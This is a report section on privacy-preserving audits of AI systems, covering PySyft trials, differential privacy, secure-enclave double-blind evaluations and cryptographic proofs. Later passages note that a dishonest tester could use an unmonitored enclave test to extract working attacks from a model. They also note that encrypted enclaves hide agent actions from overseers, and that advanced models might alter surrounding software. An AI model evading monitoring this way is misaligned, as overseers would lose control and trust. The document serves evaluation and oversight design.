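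The researcher has to trust the owner even more. The owner reads the code, can refuse an awkward question, and could run the analysis on edited data or change the answer. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that owners have had the right to refuse any question in the uses of PySyft so far. They suggest that laws could require owners to accept important research. OpenMined was developing a way to hide the researcher's code, and had proposed checks that would catch an owner who deleted records or swapped one model for another.

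Ordinary remote execution therefore protects only the owner's secrets, because the owner reviews the evaluator's code and will read any test questions in it. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute have tried hiding the questions as well, using a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. Another solution is a neutral body that sees both sides' secrets and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides have to trust the body, and the developer has to give up some control of the test.

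### Trials on real and public data

Only the first two trials in the table used a company's real production data.

| Trial | Data | What protected the results |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 2023 | About 70 million real records of posts shown to users | Random noise and a limit on queries |
| Dailymotion, 2023 | 10 million real records of recommended videos | Staff approval of every query |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Over 200,000 documents, assembled for a demonstration | Inspection, then release of a summary |
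| Statistics agencies, 2024 | Open data, for a demonstration | Release of a single count |

LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video site, took part through the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, companies and civil society groups. The alliance formed after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019 and streamed the attack online. Its members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms spread extremist material, but companies were unwilling to hand over their users' records. So four outside researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, sent their queries through PySyft.

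The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each algorithm spread its recommendations. The coefficient is 0 if every item is recommended equally often and close to 1 if a single item gets almost all the recommendations. The table gives the results that Wagh and colleagues report.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share of recommendations going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, traditional | 0.28 | 23% |
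| LinkedIn, AI-based | 0.31 | 25% |
| Dailymotion B | 0.44 | 48% |
| Dailymotion A | 0.68 | 75% |

The comparison within each company is more reliable than the one between them, because the two companies' records may not measure the same thing. According to OpenDP, which made the privacy software for the LinkedIn study, each LinkedIn record covered only the top post in a user's feed for one session.

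On Dailymotion, algorithm A handled 77% of traffic and recommended videos with every level of violent or sexual content, while two others recommended only videos with milder content. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately promote the most suggestive videos. This finding is useful, but it does not answer the Christchurch Call's original question about extremism.

The LinkedIn study also found that the share of posts about technology, finance and law was two to three times those industries' share of US jobs. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence of algorithmic bias, but it could equally mean that people in those industries post more often than other workers. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have to compare the posts the algorithm chose with all the posts it could have chosen.

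LinkedIn's mock dataset was small and tidy, while the real one had many extreme values, so code that worked on the mock data sometimes failed on the real data. The researchers had to learn about the real data through repeated queries.

*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an entry in a UK government collection, cites these trials as proof that privacy and trade secrets are no longer legitimate reasons to refuse outside audits. But it also warns that PySyft was not yet ready for trials on private data without OpenMined's help. Trials with two willing companies and four researchers are a promising start, but they do not show that the method works when a company has something to hide.

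### A search through training data

The research group EleutherAI tested whether an outsider could find dangerous material in a model's training data without reading the data. EleutherAI hosted a dataset that combined public web text with a non-public collection from the UK's AI institute, which had a lot of information about three fairly harmless biological agents. An evaluator then used PySyft to search the dataset for these agents. The search gave a document a high score if it often used a search word that was rare in other documents.

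| Search word | Precision: share of flagged documents that were relevant | Recall: share of relevant documents that the search flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

The search could show that the dataset contained such material, which was its purpose. It would be much worse at showing that a dataset contained none, because it missed up to 43% of the relevant documents. EleutherAI could calculate these rates only because it knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know that about a company's real training data, so EleutherAI recommends that evaluators measure their search method's accuracy before they start.

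EleutherAI inspected the flagged documents before releasing a summary. A less honest company could use the same step to remove embarrassing results. EleutherAI acknowledges that evaluators still need assurance that their code ran as written and on the promised data.

### Work with statistics agencies

National statistics agencies have a similar problem when they want to compare records across borders. The US Census Bureau, Statistics Canada and Italy's Istat each ran PySyft on their own computers, and a United Nations laboratory connected them. Canada's agency matched records with Italy's in February 2024 and with the American bureau's that May. From the second match, the analyst learned only that the two datasets had 813 records in common, according to OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy*.

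*A New Model for International, Privacy-Preserving Data Science* (Mitchell, 2024), a Census Bureau presentation, reports that this first phase used open data, although OpenMined describes the data as census records with names and addresses. The agencies planned to use synthetic data next, and private data only in a third phase. The trial therefore showed that three governments could connect their systems, but it put no private data at risk. Mitchell also cautioned that many privacy tools were still in development and not ready for regular use.

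Developing countries have had some part in this work. Brazil's statistics office helped demonstrate PySyft at a conference in June 2024, according to OpenMined.

### How results leak

Answers to queries can reveal private records even when the records never leave the owner's server. Suppose a researcher asks a health ministry how many people in a district have HIV, and the answer is 12. The researcher then asks for the number excluding anyone born on 3 May 1984, and the answer is 11. Anyone who sees both answers and knows the only resident born that day can tell that this person has HIV.

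Neither question looks suspicious on its own, and two reviewers might approve them a month apart. A rule against releasing counts below ten would not help, since both answers are above ten. The ministry could compare each new question with every earlier one, but this soon becomes impractical, and the researcher may also have information from elsewhere.

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to every answer. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the method that produces the noisy answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

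Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In other words, including a person's record can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that record. The same limit applies to leaving the record out, because D and D′ can change places. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everyone else's record.

The usual way to protect a count is to add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is set to 1/ε. The chance that the noise is larger than t, in either direction, is e^(−εt). This chance is 5% when t ≈ 3/ε. The table applies this to the 12 patients with HIV.

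| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one person's record can multiply the chance of an answer | 2.72 | 1.11 |
| Highest an attacker's suspicion about one person can rise, starting from 50% | About 73% | About 52% |
| Range that contains the released count 95% of the time | 9 to 15 | −18 to 42 |

At ε = 0.1 the noise protects the patients well but makes the answer useless, and the answer may even be negative. The same noise would hardly matter in a count of 12,000, where an error of 30 is 0.25%. Differential privacy therefore suits national totals much better than counts for villages or rare diseases.

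It also protects only individuals. LinkedIn's noise hid what any one user saw but was not meant to hide how the company's algorithm behaved. Similarly, noise would not help a ministry conceal high infection rates around a mine, which is usually a good thing.

### Why repeated queries use up the protection

Each noisy answer reveals a little, and the losses add up. If two answers have separate noise, the limits multiply, so e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). In general,

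ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k.

Fifty questions at ε = 0.1 each add up to a total ε of 5. Including a person's record could then make a set of answers up to 148 times as likely, and an attacker's suspicion could rise from 50% to more than 99%. These are worst-case figures, and more careful accounting can give lower ones, but protection still weakens with each question.

An attacker can remove most of the noise by averaging repeated answers. If the ministry answers the HIV question 100 times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time, the standard deviation of the average's error falls from 1.4 patients to 0.14. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number will then almost always give the true count, 12. The ministry could store its first answer and repeat it, but the attacker could ask the same question in different words.

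Owners therefore set a privacy budget, a maximum for ε_total, and stop answering when the researcher has used it up. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that enforces such a budget automatically for marketing analysts. Researchers who might share their answers should be given one budget between them, because otherwise two of them could each use up a full one.

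This makes good mock data more valuable. Each time the code runs on the real records and returns a noisy answer, it uses up some of the budget, even if the researcher learns only that the code needs fixing.

### A health ministry tests a foreign model

Suppose a health ministry is considering a foreign company's model that reads clinic notes and flags patients who may have tuberculosis. The ministry has 40,000 old records with laboratory results, but the law forbids it to send them abroad. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

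Remote execution runs an outsider's code where the data is kept, and in this case the model has to be there too. The ministry can download the model if its weights are open. If the weights are secret, the company might license a copy for the ministry's server, but it would then have to trust the ministry not to leak it. That risk is easier to accept for a small medical model than for a frontier one.

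If a company offers only hosted access, the ministry would have to send the notes to the company's computers, which would be an export even if the company deleted them a second later. The ministry could send synthetic notes instead, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* found that synthetic data tends to hide disparities between groups. A secure enclave might let a secret model process the real notes without the company seeing the notes or the ministry seeing the model.

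Suppose the company licenses a copy. The ministry could run the test as follows:

1. It puts the model and the records on a server with no internet connection. It also records a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that it can later check whether the company is selling the same version.
2. Its nurses write 200 mock notes, with the missing ages, odd abbreviations and mixed languages of real ones.
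3. A university team writes code that runs the model and counts, for each region, how many confirmed tuberculosis patients it flagged and how many it missed.
4. Two reviewers, one of them unconnected with the purchase, check that the code produces only this table.
5. The code runs on the real records, adds noise and produces the table for release.

The ministry sets a total budget of ε = 1 and uses half of it for the regional table. Each patient appears in only one cell, so this 0.5 covers the whole table, however many regions it has. At this setting, the noise in each cell is below about 6 in 95% of cases.

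| Place | Confirmed patients | Patients the model missed | Effect of noise of 6 on the missed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large region | 2,000 | 300 | The miss rate changes from 15% to about 15.3% |
| Remote district | 20 | 3 | The count could appear as anything from 0 to 9 |

In the large region, the noise matters less than ordinary sampling error, which is about 1.6 percentage points. In the remote district, it hides whether the model works at all. This is a serious drawback, because a model may fail most often for small groups, such as speakers of a minority language. But only results that leave the ministry need noise. Its authorised staff can check the exact figures before deciding whether to use the model in the district.

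If the team then wants to compare languages, the ministry could use another 0.3 of the budget and keep 0.2 for a final check. After that, the team would have to stop or wait for records from new patients, who would have their own budget.

The company will probably ask to see the notes of patients its model missed, so that it can improve the model. EleutherAI suggested that an owner might release a few documents in such cases, but this is much riskier with medical notes than with web pages. The ministry's nurses could instead write new notes that illustrate the same kind of mistake by the model. Keeping the real notes secret also lets the ministry use them to test the next version.

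The university team has to trust the ministry, just as outside researchers had to trust LinkedIn. A minister who has already announced the new system may not want to publish a bad result. The parties should therefore agree in advance which tables the ministry will release, and the team should be free to say publicly if the ministry withholds one.

In countries with no central database, each hospital can run the same code on its own records and split its result into random shares. For example, a hospital where the model missed 7 patients could send the numbers 412, 903 and 692 to three servers, one to each. They add up to 2,007, which counts as 7 because everyone has agreed to ignore the thousands. Each server adds the shares it gets from all the hospitals, and the three sums add up to the national total, again ignoring the thousands. A hospital's result can be recovered only if all three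 servers pool their shares. Wagh and colleagues tried a similar scheme on sleep scores with 1,000 participating computers, and it took about a minute.

The ministry has laboratory results only for patients whom somebody chose to test, so even a well-run evaluation can't show how the model performs on other patients, whatever privacy method it uses. If clinics have long overlooked tuberculosis in women, for instance, the records won't show how many of those cases the model would miss. The ministry could find out by testing a random sample of new patients, but that would cost more than the software.

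PySyft is free, but a small ministry would need help installing it and people who can review code. The ministry could follow the statistics agencies' plan and practise on open data, then on synthetic data, before using patient records. For a single test it may not need PySyft, because a locked server, a short program that two people have read, and a strict rule about what may leave the building would do much the same job.

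## Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Remote execution protects the model but lets the model's owner see the evaluator's questions. A secure enclave can hide both the model and the questions. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should be unable to read. The owner puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed result comes out.

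Test questions leak often enough to justify the effort. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

### From key exchange to deletion

The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret number, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate, temporary key.

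The hardware uses the signing key to produce an attestation, a signed report of which software the enclave is running. The report identifies the software by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a single character.

Suppose Kenya's AI safety institute wants to test an American developer's model with 500 private questions about mobile-money fraud. The steps below combine Trask and colleagues' procedure with a similar one from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

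1. The institute and the developer agree on what the test program will do and what result it will release.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
4. Each side sends the enclave a random number and gets back an attestation that contains this number, the public key and the hashes of the software. The random number proves that the report is new, and the signature proves that the public key belongs to this enclave.
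5. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
6. The developer encrypts the weights and the institute encrypts the questions. The enclave decrypts both in its protected memory.
7. The program runs and releases the score, with a second attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
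8. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, so nobody can read whatever data remains.

The fifth step is useful only if the institute knows what software a hash stands for. Developers can solve this with reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. The software must also have no way in or out except the agreed one. If the operating system allowed remote log-in, for instance, an administrator could change the program after both sides had checked it.

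Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, the institute to protect its scoring method and the developer to protect its model's design. Trask and colleagues let each side black out passages if software first confirms that those passages use only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying numbers. None of these functions can send data anywhere, so a reviewer can accept a passage without reading it.

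Schnabl and colleagues would put the second attestation in a public log and also run the model in an enclave when it serves ordinary customers. A bank in Nairobi could then check that the model answering its questions is the one that passed the test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that already does part of this. The service runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions Microsoft has approved.

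### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried the method in 2024 using only public material. OpenAI's GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private model, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's private test.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server for its own asset. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. As in other PySyft projects, a researcher wrote the code with mock assets, but here both organisations had to review and sign it. The enclave then received the real assets over encrypted connections, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

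The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call. (Beers and Toner's looser figure of "under two hours" is for running the evaluation once the assets were in place.) The 28 minutes do not appear to include setting up the servers, opening the firewalls or getting approval to take part, so a first test between two organisations would take much longer.

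The trial showed that a government body and an AI company could agree on a computation, each keep a veto over it, and run it without handing over their assets. It did not show that either would trust the method with a real secret. A real test would also need to hide more than this one did. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, and Beers and Toner report that Anthropic could read the evaluation code.

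The trial is also weak evidence about frontier models. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would take up 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The GPUs would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of that traffic could reveal something about the model even if nobody could read the data. Beers and Toner wrote that the foundational research was complete and that reaching frontier scale needed only significant engineering. This seems too optimistic, since the people who ran the trial listed leaks through timing as a problem that still needed research.

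### The 2026 agreement and Google's trials

In March 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, model or test must remain confidential. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement does not specify a model, test or timetable, so it is evidence of official interest but not yet of progress. The research could still matter to foreign institutes, because American developers may be more willing to accept a method their own government helped develop.

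In August, Google let two outside groups test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model, in the first test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trials. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI verification, used unpublished prompts that no model had ever processed, from a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the two groups could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

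Of these tests, Singapore's would be the easiest for Kenya's institute to copy. A small country's public body tested a foreign company's model on local problems and kept its questions for future tests. It did not need its own GPUs, because the parties can rent the enclave and control it from an ordinary computer.

The trials had several weaknesses, most of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 report:

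- Some of Google's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect it all or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knew this and went ahead.
- Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild exactly the same file.
- Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.
- The report gives neither the model's scores nor the running time, so it does not help anyone plan a larger test.

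Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. The trials protected well against accidents, such as an engineer adding logged prompts to the next training set. They protected less well against deliberate cheating by Google, although that would have required Google to subvert its own security system.

Google and OpenMined call the model "frontier class", which is a generous label. The model was more than a year old, since Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, and the enclave had one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to use clusters of many machines.

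Enclaves can already hold much larger models on one machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with up to 397 billion parameters on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, with encrypted links between them. Together, those GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the trillion-parameter model in the example. But Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection worked.

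### What the alternatives cost

An enclave's users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cryptography can replace much of this trust with mathematics, but it is far slower.

Multi-party computation keeps a model's weights and users' questions secret by splitting them into random shares held by several servers, which exchange messages throughout the calculation. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a system called PUMA needed about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take nearly 42 hours. PUMA uses three servers and assumes that all of them follow the procedure and do not pool their shares.

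These messages would especially burden an institute with a slow connection. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about 60 gigabytes of traffic for one such system and 285 for another. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the first would take 80 minutes and the second more than six hours.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The institute would encrypt its question, the developer would run the model on the encrypted question, and only the institute could decrypt the answer. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 366 seconds for a 128-token input on one H100, down from 1,652 seconds with an earlier method. That covers one pass through the model, which normally needs one pass for each token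 of its answer. The system hides the question but does not aim to protect the weights. It also assumes that the developer runs the right model, so a dishonest developer could substitute a safer one.

A zero-knowledge proof can detect that substitution, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use such proofs to show that a particular model reached a particular score:

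1. The auditor and the model's owner agree on how to calculate the score. It could be, for example, the probability that the model gives to a set of correct answers or refusals.
2. The owner sends the auditor a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
3. The auditor reveals the questions.
4. The owner calculates the score and produces a proof that the committed weights gave that score on those questions.
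5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

The order prevents the owner from training the model on the questions before the test. But the owner sees the questions in step 3, so the institute would have to write new ones for its next test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits had the same limitation.

The table compares the methods. Its figures come from different machines and different tasks, so only the large differences mean much.

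| Method | Time | Largest model tested | What stays hidden | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with GPUs | 1% to 3% slower than normal if well configured; 30% to 40% with standard software | 397 billion parameters | Weights and questions | The chipmakers, whoever can touch the machine, and any service that checks the attestation |
| Multi-party computation | About 5 minutes per token | 7 billion | Weights and questions | The servers' operators, who must follow the procedure and not pool their shares |
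| Homomorphic encryption | About 6 minutes per pass | 8 billion | Questions | The developer, who must run the right model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters | 13 billion | Weights | The owner, who must not reuse or leak the questions |

Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the enclave business, but *Trusted Model Environment* cites other tests that put the slowdown below 7%. The figure for zero-knowledge proofs leaves out some of the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that a complete proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds with an older system. Proofs that check only a random sample of the calculation can handle bigger models, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run with 70 billion parameters. With sampling, an owner who cheats risks being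 caught, whereas a complete proof makes cheating practically impossible. The sampled method in *Towards Verifiable AI* also reveals some of the weights.

An enclave without a GPU is much slower than one with a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in a processor-only enclave on Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on an unprotected GPU. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU. In *SpliTEE* (2026), smaller models ran 13 times slower on an ordinary processor than on a GPU, and 14 times slower in a processor's enclave. Compressing Llama also changed the model being tested. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

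The choice of method depends on the length of the answers. The international safeguards test uses roughly 700,000 tokens per language. At the speeds that Schnabl and colleagues measured, this would take about an hour and cost $0.84 on the unprotected GPU, or more than four days and $41 in the processor-only enclave. Multi-party computation, at five minutes per token, would take more than six years. But a test of 1,000 short multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about three and a half days with multi-party computation and just over four with homomorphic encryption. An institute could therefore use cryptography for a short test of a small model, but it needs an enclave to collect long answers from a large one.

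### How researchers have broken enclaves

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They bypassed the protection of recent Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching a device to a server's memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor's enclave.

Both manufacturers replied that they do not claim their products resist such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. Four months earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had written that enclaves encrypt memory to defeat even physical attacks, so some designers of AI audits had expected more protection than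 the manufacturers promise.

Some attacks on secure hardware need only software, not physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that recovers the secret behind the chip's attestation key on one generation of AMD's server processors. An institute should ask which chip a test will use and refuse any generation with a known vulnerability to such attacks.

A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a single look at a machine's memory. The thief could use it to sign a false report from an ordinary computer. The report would pass the victim's checks, and the victim would then send its secrets to an unprotected machine. To limit this risk, the parties could agree in advance on a list of individual chips and reject reports from any others. They would also have to trust whoever had looked after those chips since they left the factory.

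### A machine in another country

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents space from a large cloud provider, which guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the servers. It is less reassuring if the building is in a country whose government wants the secrets inside. That government can send in its own engineers, and the attestation will not show that they were there. An attestation also doesn't normally show where a machine is.

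The parties should therefore consider who would lose more from a leak. The Kenyan institute could replace stolen fraud questions in a few weeks, but the developer could never recall stolen weights. It makes sense to run that test in the developer's country, or in a third country that both sides trust, and to accept some risk to the questions.

A health ministry that tests a foreign tuberculosis model on patients' notes may need the enclave to be in its own country, because the law may forbid it to export even encrypted notes. Trask and colleagues report that MLCommons has already tested encrypted medical imaging models in a Google enclave. But the ministry would need a suitable machine, and in some countries the supplier would first need an American licence for the chips.

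The parties can also make tampering harder by choosing the machine at random on the day of the test, having inspectors from both sides watch it, and deleting everything as soon as the test ends. If a spy agency had tampered with five of 200 eligible machines, a random choice would pick one of them only 2.5% of the time. These precautions suit a one-day test, but a model that serves customers from the same building for a year gives an attacker much more time.

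### When the chips, the cloud and the model are American

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against the user. In Google's trials, the model, the cloud, the verification service and the chips (from Intel and Nvidia) all came from American companies. These are separate businesses with reputations to protect, but the US government has authority over all of them. In June 2026, a private letter from that government led Anthropic to shut off two models within a day.

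There is no public evidence that the US government has made a chipmaker falsify an attestation. If it did, an institute in Nairobi would probably never find out. The institute can rebuild and check much of an enclave's software, but it has to accept the lowest layers as supplied by the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every user, so a cloud operator cannot alter them for one victim. This offers less protection against the manufacturer, because the manufacturer signs the layers.

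Whether a test is possible can also depend on the supplier. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that attestation for Intel's enclaves requires contact with Intel's online service, while AMD's chips produce their reports locally. A government that fears sanctions may prefer AMD's design, though it still needs AMD's certificates to check the reports.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. They admit that this makes secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each of two enclaves. Falsifying both results requires controlling both enclaves, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.25%. But the secrets leak if the attacker controls at least one, which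 has a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The chances are not independent if one government can give orders to both manufacturers, so a second American chip would help less than this calculation implies.

A country that made its own enclave chips could avoid some of this dependence, but few developing countries are close to doing so. For most of them, the practical alternative to an American enclave is to send the questions through the developer's API, where the developer can read them. The enclave is clearly better for tests of fraud or hate speech. But if a test contains a list of unrepaired flaws in a national payment system, the possibility of foreign government access is a good reason to run it at home on an open-weight model, even a weaker one.

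### Private tests can still be dangerous

An enclave hides a test, but if an evaluator asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the answer is just as dangerous after it leaves the enclave. In the AVERI trial, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them themselves. An institute that did this with questions about weapons would need a secure room, vetted staff and rules for destroying the answers.

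The parties could instead let only the score leave the enclave, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design, where the answers disappear when the enclave shuts down. But another model would then have to grade the answers inside the enclave, and automated judges have made many mistakes in languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili. For those languages, the program could release a small random sample of answers for people to check, after removing the most dangerous ones.

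Privacy also deprives the developer of one of its main safeguards, because it cannot monitor the requests or answers in a double-blind test. A dishonest tester, or someone who stole the tester's login details, could use the test to get working attacks from a model without refusal training. Before approving the program, the developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number and length of answers that leave the enclave, or by running its own filter inside it. The filter should act only on what leaves, because blocking harmful answers before they are graded would spoil the test.

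An enclave that keeps outsiders from reading its contents may still let the model inside connect to outside systems. Testers therefore have to keep agents off the internet, especially because encryption would make it harder for anyone to see what an agent was doing. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help with very advanced models, because an enclave might stop at once if a model changed the software around it. That would require repeated checks during the run, whereas Asad and Grunseid describe attestation as a measurement of the software loaded at launch, which would not by itself reveal a later change.
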